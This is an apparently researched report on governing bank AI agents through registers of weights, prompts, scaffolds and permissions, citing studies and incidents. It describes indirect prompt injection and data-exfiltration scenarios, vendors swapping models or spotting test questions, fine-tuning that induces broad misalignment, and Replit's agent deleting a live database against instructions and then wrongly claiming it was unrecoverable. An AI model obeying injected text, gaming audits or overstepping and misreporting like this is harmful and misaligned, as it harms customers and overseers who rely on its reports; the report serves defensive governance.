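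AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much run-time computation affects performance. It estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take people roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases that length to roughly 14 hours. On software engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

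Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, defends training compute thresholds with data from public benchmarks. A model had to use far more tokens at run time to match the score of one trained with ten times as much compute. He puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but his token counts (1.6 million against 111,300) give about 14 times. Either way, run-time compute is an inefficient substitute for training compute. He also finds that scores eventually level off, and that models with more training do better at any given run-time budget.

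His work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed agreement depends on such thresholds. He acknowledges that most of the benchmarks cover science and mathematics, that the training compute of many models is an estimate, and that he didn't study repeated attempts. On its simulated attacks, AISI saw gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no levelling off. Progress was log-linear, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same number of steps. Each extra token therefore added less, as Ruiloba Portilla found elsewhere.

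Training is a one-off cost, but the extra run-time cost comes with every task, so a company that answers millions of customers would rather pay for a better-trained model. A criminal with one valuable target might accept a bill 25 times higher.

Ord's second argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could use heavy run-time computation to produce good training examples, train a better model of similar size on them, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for this are in place, partly because the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. But public data can't show whether developers are doing it.

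Ord suggests one possible fix, a lower threshold of around 10²⁴ for models that developers have trained to make good use of run-time computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses counting all the computation used to develop and use a model, with cloud companies keeping track. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive, since someone would have to learn what customers were using the computers for. The evidence best supports Ansari's position that thresholds are useful for a first selection but can't govern what happens after training.

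*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting ability at several levels of run-time computation instead of as a single score. If a bank's entry for a set of weights includes a test result, it should also give the token limit used in the test. An engineer who raises an agent's limit well above that figure can no longer rely on the result.

### How small a change to weights can matter

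Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the computation that the EU's one-third rule requires. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it harmless questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

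Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples. The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the problem.

The change to the weights can be very small. Betley and colleagues cite other work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights using only two lists of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the two lists contain 8,192 numbers in total, about 0.05% of the nearly 17 million in the table.

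Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a smaller model but questioned how robust it is. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to stop the misbehaviour, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. A bank should therefore be wary of a supplier's assurance that a little extra training has fixed a model.

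Ordinary training data can weaken safety too. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless material such as mathematics, code and legal text, in 16 combinations. The average rate at which the models refused harmful requests, measured across seven tests, fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code lowered it from 78.1% to 13.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 0.3 percentage points for Qwen3 4B. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but a drop of 64.5 points is unlikely to be.

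Seth and colleagues also describe a lending assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four points, from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals on these prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, which Seth and colleagues call a collapse, though the model had refused very few before fine-tuning. The percentages for these prompts are all multiples of 1/24, so there may have been only 24 of them. Even so, a bank that relied on the general tests would have missed the change.

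Public fine-tunes vary just as much. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight relatives of a small Llama model with the official version and found that they scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. One of the eight was the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The other seven scored about 3.1 points lower on average, ranging from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher.

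Compressing a model can change its safety behaviour, even though compression isn't meant to teach it anything. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B and a 4-bit copy on 400 prompts designed to get around safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it wasn't simply safer. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

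Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the way the software rounded the weights. A 4-bit format from another program did not shift either model. Kaya tested only three small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive. But "4-bit copy of Llama" is too vague for a register entry, which should identify the exact file. Somebody should also compare that file's behaviour with the original's.

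### When the vendor changes the model but not its name

A bank that uses a model through a vendor can't calculate a hash of the weights, and the vendor may change the model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including fine-tuning, quantization, distillation and a new system prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers vendors that secretly substitute a cheaper model. A dishonest vendor could do this for only some requests, or recognise test questions and send them to the right model.

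Outside tests can catch some substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a service returns too many answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. It first adjusts for temperature and other settings that honest hosts may legitimately set differently. The test raised no false alarms on 26 honest services. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, it could detect when 10% of the answers came from the wrong model.

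For this test, the auditor scores answers on its own computer, so it needs a copy of the advertised model. The test suits open models from hosting companies but not closed models, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold. For a closed model, the bank can compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. It could run the dispute agent on the same 200 old complaints every week, with payments switched off and the prompt and software unchanged. If the agent usually approves about 120 refunds and one week approves 90, something has probably changed, since chance alone would typically move the count by 7 or less. The bank wouldn't know what the vendor had done, but it would know to test the agent again.

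### How weights do on the five questions

Weights are a poor guide to the risk of harm. A bank might use one model both to summarise meeting notes and to pay refunds. A single risk rating for the weights would be too high for the note-taker or too low for the refund agent. Registering weights does capture the effects of fine-tuning, if every new weights file gets its own entry.

Two people should get the same count of weights if they both count each distinct file, or each dated version name, and link it to its parent. Without that rule, one person might count a model and its ten compressed copies as one item, while another might count them as eleven.

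The vendor controls the weights, while the bank decides which version to use and when to upgrade. The bank can't hold the vendor's engineers to account as it can its own staff, but it can name an employee to make those decisions. If the bank fine-tunes a model itself, the team that did so should own the result, because it has the training data and is best placed to measure and repair any damage from the fine-tuning.

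A model's weights stay the same through routine changes to an agent, such as when staff rewrite its prompt. The weights are therefore a good basis for a component record but a bad unit for approval, because an approval attached to them would remain valid however many times the prompt was rewritten.

An auditor can check a file on the bank's servers in minutes by recalculating its hash. For a remote model, the auditor has only the version name in the request logs and the results of outside tests. The entry should therefore state whether the bank has verified the identity of the weights or is relying on the vendor's word.

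## Registering system prompts and scaffolds

A register of weights misses changes to the prompt and scaffold, but this would matter little if such changes hardly affected the agent. Researchers have tested how much they matter by running one model in several scaffolds, mostly on programming tasks. They usually count the system prompt and tools as part of the scaffold, or harness, so most of their results show the effect of the prompt, tools and other scaffolding together.

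### One model in several scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs in total. On two of the sets, it compared a scaffold built for that type of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and in 11 of 12 on repairing software.

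On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. Kapoor and colleagues also report that one web agent cost $1,577 to run and another, with nearly equal accuracy, cost $171. But those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffold may explain only part of the ninefold difference.

The scaffold can determine which of two models performs better. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and task set. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a scaffold called OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a scaffold with fewer features, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI, compared with $19.94 in a third scaffold, where it solved five fewer tasks.

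Two other papers show how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model's score fell from 43.1 to 25.0 when only the scaffold changed. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of office-style tasks in one scaffold and 69.8% in another, while GLM-5.1's completion rate varied by less than one percentage point across four scaffolds.

Other experiments found almost no difference between scaffolds. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it about half the time. Some people suspected that METR's simple in-house scaffolds led it to underestimate models, so a METR researcher repeated the measurement with two commercial products. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Code beat the in-house scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings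 of the results with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people usually work alongside these products, whereas its tests ran without human input.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order with every scaffold. Average scores across the three attempts differed more, by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistent a model was.

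### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement is chance, because most studies ran each combination only once or twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did switching the scaffold. Switching the model changed 26%. With so few tasks, a test would miss a real difference of 13 percentage points about half the time.

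If 13% of outcomes changed on a repeat, about 8 of the 63 would change, and some of those changes would cancel out. Claude's lead of five tasks over GPT in OpenHands could therefore be luck, but luck is a much weaker explanation for Claude's fall from 36 solved tasks to 19.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the dispute agent, but it is also one of the smallest, with 15 retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks in its best scaffold and 6 in its worst. A Claude model solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat with nothing changed, so chance alone could account for a good part of GPT-4o's four-task gap.

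Large differences often come from a specific mismatch between a model and a scaffold. In Liu and Han's larger test of 445 tasks, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, likely because of a limit on the length of each response. When the model hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. But with a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other scaffolds.

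Li and colleagues found similar faults in their logs. One model, Kimi K3, kept sending an editing request without a required field, and OpenHands stopped 48 of its runs for repeating the same failed action. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. A one-line description of an agent probably wouldn't mention these settings.

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), switching scaffolds changed the success rate by at most 8 points but the number of tokens by a factor of 40. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching gain in quality. Using more tokens raises the bill, but it doesn't make an agent more likely to issue a wrong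 refund.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide the most direct evidence on which unit to test. They reanalysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate whether a ranking would hold up under other test conditions. Their measure is

reliability = V / (V + E)

where V is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked, and E is the variation that comes from test conditions and can change the order. For complete combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine task sets. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because the tests used only two or three scaffolds each.

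Part of this gap follows from the definition. If one model does unusually well in one scaffold, that advantage counts towards V when ranking combinations and towards E when ranking models. The small number of scaffolds also makes the estimates for models uncertain. Even so, a bank that wants to know how its agent will perform should test the combination it plans to run.

### Safety scores

The experiments so far measured whether agents completed their tasks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change a model's safety scores. He gave six models about 2,600 test items on bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question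 into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately and combined the answers.

The first two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer them as open questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that this change of format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The drop may therefore be due more to the change of format than to the model becoming less safe.

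An agent can lose information in the same way. If the dispute agent's scaffold splits a complaint into parts, the part used to decide on the refund might not include the sentence in which the customer says she cancelled on time. Nobody would see the omission by reading the system prompt.

Averages also hid large effects in individual models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change for the two models was one point. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports the same kind of cancellation in task performance. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. However, he mostly used simple research scaffolds, and none of his questions involved an agent that could make payments.

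### Prompt and scaffold failures in public products

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

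Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that fed into the bot restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines by running ablations, tests in which engineers remove one piece at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to match the tone of a post and reply like a human, which led it to echo extremist users.

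By then xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, but Willison found that the line about offending people wasn't in the published history. He had first suspected a different pair of lines, which xAI had published. An investigator who relied on the public record would have started with the wrong lines.

The old instructions explain why the behaviour began that night, but Grok's weights may help explain how bad it became. Willison quotes a comment by Ian Bicking that a prompt tweak couldn't push other companies' models into such behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thinks Grok's training and the material it collects probably played a part.

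Anthropic's case was less dramatic but lasted longer. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed this on April 7.
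- On March 26, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on April 20.

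None of these changes altered the model's weights. Anthropic says they affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not its API, through which customers call the models directly. A bank's dispute agent built with the toolkit could have become worse that spring, while an agent that called the same model from the bank's own software would have stayed the same. Ben Sghaier observes that users regularly report a decline after a scaffold update and consistently blame the model.

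| Change | Part that changed | Would a register of system prompts show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Only if it copies the prompt that is running |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | No |
| Claude Code, March 4 | Default effort setting | No |
| Claude Code, March 26 | Code that manages the conversation | No |
| Claude Code, April 16 | System prompt | Yes |

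Anthropic tested the April change internally for several weeks before release without seeing a decline, and found the drop only later, with a broader set of evaluations. Small drops are hard to detect. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, testers need roughly 2,900 independent runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 77%. A weekly test on 200 old complaints would catch a serious fault in the dispute agent but would probably miss a drop that small.

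### The text a model actually reads

Developers usually store a prompt as a template with gaps that the software fills in each time it runs. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in public software projects, gives an example with gaps for the user's question, a list of search results and some column names. xAI's public prompts are also templates. A register that holds only the template therefore doesn't show the full prompt the model received on a given day.

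The dispute agent's template might contain the refund rules and leave space for the complaint, pages from the dispute manual and notes from earlier cases. The scaffold then adds its own text. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool descriptions that three scaffolds send with every step, and found about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. If the bank writes 500 words of rules and runs them in a commercial scaffold, the vendor may have written most of the agent's standing instructions.

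Instructions that look fine separately can conflict when the software combines them. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test in which agents were supposed to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information. The scaffold's instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. As a result, some models lost marks for explaining why they had no answer instead of leaving it blank.

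Retrieved text can also work as an instruction, even if nobody at the bank wrote or approved it. Attackers can hide commands in material that an agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In February 2025, Willison described a post on X that paired a made-up word with a hidden request for a haiku. When a user mentioned the word, Grok found the post and replied with a haiku.

Search results can change an agent's behavior even without an attacker. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier incident and called itself "MechaHitler". The prompt was the same before and after the joke spread, and only the search results had changed. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

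The dispute agent's memory has the same problem. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved her refund, and the agent saves this in its case notes, the agent may treat it as a fact in its next run. The bank can reduce the risk by labelling such text as a customer's claim, but a model may ignore the label. Leaving text out can also cause harm, as the bug in Claude Code showed.

So the bank needs two records. One is the template's history in a version control system such as Git, which stores every version of a file with its author and date. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) argues for version control tools designed for prompts, and for keeping prompts compatible with new versions of the model. A prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with the next, so staff should record which model they tested each version with.

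The other record is the run log, which should include the versions of the template, scaffold and manual the agent used, and either the final text or enough information to rebuild it. The log will contain customers' complaints and card details, so the bank has to restrict access and decide how long to keep it. If money was paid or refused, it would be sensible to keep the text at least until the customer can no longer challenge the decision.

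### When the vendor keeps the prompt secret

Many vendors don't publish their prompts. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, though xAI also has a public collection. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison turned it into a public change history. Customers couldn't build such a history for most commercial agents.

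Asking a model to reveal a secret prompt isn't a reliable way to obtain it. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy had refused to reveal its prompt, although parts of it sometimes appeared. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that the parts that appeared might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

Vendors have some reason to keep prompts private, since competitors could copy them and attackers could study them for weaknesses. A bank could instead ask for a version number or hash of the prompt, and for notice before the prompt changes. The hash would reveal nothing about the wording, but the bank would know when to repeat its tests. It would still have to trust the vendor to calculate the hash from the text in use, and xAI's published record failed on this point.

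### One entry per prompt

Some organisations may treat each prompt as a separate item to approve, as some banks did with spreadsheets, but this could fill the inventory with minor edits. For example, if a bank has forty agents, each with four prompt files that staff edit once a week, registering every version would add 8,320 entries a year. Most would record a corrected typing error or an updated phone number.

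The entries would also miss changes that matter, because a higher refund limit in the payment system leaves every prompt as it was.

Reviewers should judge a prompt edit by what it affects rather than by its length, since Anthropic's harmful change was only two short sentences. A corrected phone number needs only a quick check, but a new rule about who gets a refund should trigger a full set of tests. So should a change to the agent's general manner, because the lines that caused trouble at xAI and Anthropic were about tone and response length.

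A prompt history is still very useful to an investigator. Suppose the dispute agent starts refusing refunds for cancelled hotel bookings, and the history shows that staff edited the prompt three times that week. One edit added a line telling the agent to keep its reasoning short. The investigator can run the same past complaints several times with that line and several times without it to see whether it causes the refusals. If it does, the bank can restore the earlier version within minutes, search for the line in other agents' prompts and find out who approved it. If none of the edits makes a difference, the investigator can examine the scaffold, the manual and the model.

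Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that could reduce quality. A bank with forty agents probably couldn't do all of this for every edit, but it could for the few agents that pay out money or refuse customers.

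### How prompts and scaffolds do on the five questions

Neither a system prompt nor a scaffold is a good guide to the risk of harm. A prompt can change an agent's behaviour sharply, as at xAI, but its text doesn't show how much money the agent controls. Registering scaffolds would capture faults like the one in Claude Code's handling of reasoning, but one scaffold, like one set of weights, may serve agents with very different risks.

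Prompts are also hard to count. The dispute agent's template, its translation and the instructions for its fraud sub-agent could count as one prompt or three, and someone might also count each tool's description. A packaged scaffold with a version number is easier to count. But some scaffolds are kits of parts, and Li and colleagues had to assemble an agent from one such kit before they could test it. Two teams at a bank could build different scaffolds from the same kit and both register the kit's name.

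The employee who writes the refund rules can own the prompt, but not the whole agent. An engineering team can own a scaffold that it built or chose, including the decision to upgrade, so it makes sense to give the scaffold its own component record. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies coding scaffolds along 12 design dimensions, which is more detail than a bank needs to record. The failures described above suggest recording the version, the default effort setting, the limits on time and response length, the rules for stopping a run, and what the software removes from a long conversation.

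Every edit to a prompt creates a new version. Scaffolds change often too, and popular ones have more than two releases a day, according to Liu and Han. Most updates may be harmless. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly the same number of tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code as in a current one. But nobody can tell in advance which update will contain a serious bug, so the bank should keep a tested version running and choose when to upgrade. It may not be able to do this with a product hosted by a vendor.

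An auditor can compare a prompt file with its approved version in minutes, but the comparison misses any instructions the scaffold adds later. The auditor should therefore start from the text in the run log and work back to the file. Willison attributed the gap in xAI's public history to a manual update process, so the bank should have its release software write the record automatically.

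## Registering tool permissions and agent identities

An agent's permissions determine what it can do to other systems, whatever its weights and prompt lead it to try. A bank could therefore register each account an agent uses and the rights attached to it, as banks already do for employees. The entries are easy to check against the payment system's own record of who may pay out how much.

### How an agent gets access

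The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it an employee's account. The agent can then do everything the employee can, which is usually far more than its job requires. The logs show the employee's name beside every action, so an investigator can't tell whether the agent or the employee paid a particular refund. If the employee moves to another department, the agent's permissions change too.

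The alternative is to give the agent its own account. NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

Sometimes an agent has to act for a particular person. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, makes this possible without sharing a password. If an employee wants the dispute agent to look up card payments on her authority, the process is roughly this:

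1. The agent's software sends her to the bank's login page with a list of the rights it needs, called scopes.
2. She logs in and approves the list.
3. The login server issues a token, a piece of signed data that states the scopes and an expiry time.
4. The scaffold attaches the token to each request, and the card system checks it before answering.

A token that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than a password. But the token's scopes may show that the agent can create refunds without including the $500 limit, which the payment system enforces. An inventory entry copied from the scopes would then omit the limit.

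Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed as a common format for connectors. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), explains that MCP lets agents discover and use tools in a consistent way and relies on OAuth for authorisation. A reviewer who knows that an agent uses MCP therefore still knows little about its rights. A supplier that adds a tool to a connector may also extend what the agent can do, unless the bank keeps its own list of permitted tools.

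Some agents operate a computer through its screen and browser instead of calling specific tools. IMDA points out that such an agent can take any action a person could take on the same machine. A list of its tools would have only one item, so its register entry should describe the accounts it can log in to.

Spending limits can apply to a single payment, a customer or a period of time, and an agent usually needs more than one kind. If the dispute agent's only limit is $500 per refund, it could settle a $620 claim with two refunds of $310, and no staff member would see the case.

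IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval when an action is irreversible, unusual or high-stakes. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often approvers override the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, an employee who approves 200 refunds an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, set approval steps for an agent that handles the company's internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests after the user confirms the proposed action, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. Barring any agent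 from changing permissions is sensible, because an agent that can change them may be able to remove its own limits.

### Calculating the worst possible loss

Permissions make it possible to calculate the most that an agent could pay out wrongly before anyone notices:

maximum loss = refund limit × refunds per hour × hours until detection

Suppose the payment system accepts up to 120 refunds an hour from the dispute agent. A fault begins at 6 p.m., and nobody notices until staff arrive at 6 a.m. At $500 per refund, the bank could lose $500 × 120 × 12 = $720,000.

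The calculation should use the highest rate that the payment system accepts, because a software fault could make the agent repeat payments and a fraudster could send thousands of false claims. The agent's normal workload would give a much lower figure. It handles 3,000 complaints a month, or about four an hour, so paying everyone the maximum for 12 hours would cost about $25,000. That figure would hold only if the agent paid once per complaint and the number of complaints stayed normal.

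| Situation | Refund limit | Refunds per hour | Hours | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault overnight | $500 | 120 | 12 | $720,000 |
| Fault over a weekend | $500 | 120 | 60 | $3,600,000 |
| Overnight, higher refund limit | $5,000 | 120 | 12 | $7,200,000 |
| Overnight, lower hourly cap | $500 | 20 | 12 | $120,000 |
| Alert within an hour | $500 | 120 | 1 | $60,000 |
| Alert within an hour and lower cap | $500 | 20 | 1 | $10,000 |

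Halving any of the three factors halves the maximum loss, so the bank can start with whichever it can reduce with the least disruption. A lower refund limit would send more cases to staff, but a cap of 20 refunds an hour would rarely delay a customer, since the agent receives about four complaints an hour on average.

The bank could also cap the total refunded. If the agent approves 60 refunds a day averaging $120, it normally pays $7,200 a day, so a cap of $20,000 in any 24 hours leaves room for a busy day. The cap also limits the overnight loss to $20,000, however fast the agent pays. A cap that resets at midnight is weaker, because a fault that runs from evening to morning could use up two days' allowances.

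These figures are valid only for limits that a system enforces. If the $500 limit exists only in the prompt, the calculation should use the largest refund the payment system would accept from the agent's account. If that maximum is $10,000, the overnight figure rises to $14.4 million.

Detecting a fault doesn't necessarily stop it, either. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has closed the account it was issued to. A token with an hour left could add another $60,000 to the loss.

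### Permissions that are dangerous together

A reviewer who examines permissions one at a time can approve an agent whose permissions are dangerous in combination. The best-known example is an agent that can read private data, receive text from people the bank has no reason to trust, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

The dispute agent can read card transactions, read customers' messages and send standard letters, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a complaint that makes it email out another customer's transactions. Each ability is tolerable alone. An agent that only reads transactions can't send them to anyone, and one that only reads customers' messages has no secrets to reveal. An agent that only sends standard letters does limited harm if nobody outside can influence what it writes.

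An agent needs only two abilities to be used for theft. If it reads untrusted complaints and can pay refunds, a persuasive false claim could get it to pay out money without revealing anything private.

An agent with 12 permissions has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible sets of three, which is too many to review in practice. It is easier to tag each permission by whether it lets the agent read private data, receive untrusted input or act externally, and to look more closely at any agent that has all three tags. The check should include sub-agents, because one agent might read a complaint and pass its text to another that can send email. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which staff map how untrusted data could move through the whole system.

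The bank can then restrict one of the combined permissions. For example, the dispute agent could email only the address on the customer's file, or read only the account of the customer who complained. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a general rule for the second approach, using the example of a bank agent that helps a service representative. The agent's authority is the overlap between what the customer has authorised, what the representative may do and what the task requires.

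For example, the customer can see all her own accounts, and the representative can see every customer's accounts and refund up to $2,000. If the task requires reading three months of her card payments and refunding her up to $500, the agent should be able to do only that. A hidden instruction to fetch someone else's transactions would fail, because the customer has no right to see them.

The overlap rule doesn't help when a customer lies about her own account, for example by claiming that a manager has approved her refund. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), which covers financial agents, argues that text can be relevant, fluent and even true without giving an agent permission to act. It proposes a system in which software outside the model checks each action against declared rules and the current state of the account. For the dispute agent, a manager's approval would count only if it were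 recorded in the bank's own system.

According to IMDA, the drug company MSD by default restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own products. This prevents an agent from reading documents in one company's system and sending them through another's, but it also rules out some useful automation.

### Replit's deleted database and the need to test limits

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

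Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete data from the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Both measures limit what the agent can do even when it ignores an instruction. Someone reviewing a register of permissions could have caught the problem beforehand by asking why a coding agent needed the right to delete live data.

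A register can also be wrong. Suppose the bank tests a new agent in an environment it believes is closed, but a misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet. If the agent's instructions say that everything around it is simulated, it might treat another company's real website as part of the test.

An inventory entry based on the test's design would list no internet access, so the bank should base its permission records on what an agent can actually reach. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. For the dispute agent, a tester could request a $501 refund on a dummy account and try to open an outside website. The tester should repeat this after any change to the network or the payment system, because the change may have removed a restriction.

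*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives advice on what to do when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach explicit or implicit limits. One of its ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

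### Singapore's rules for what an agent may do

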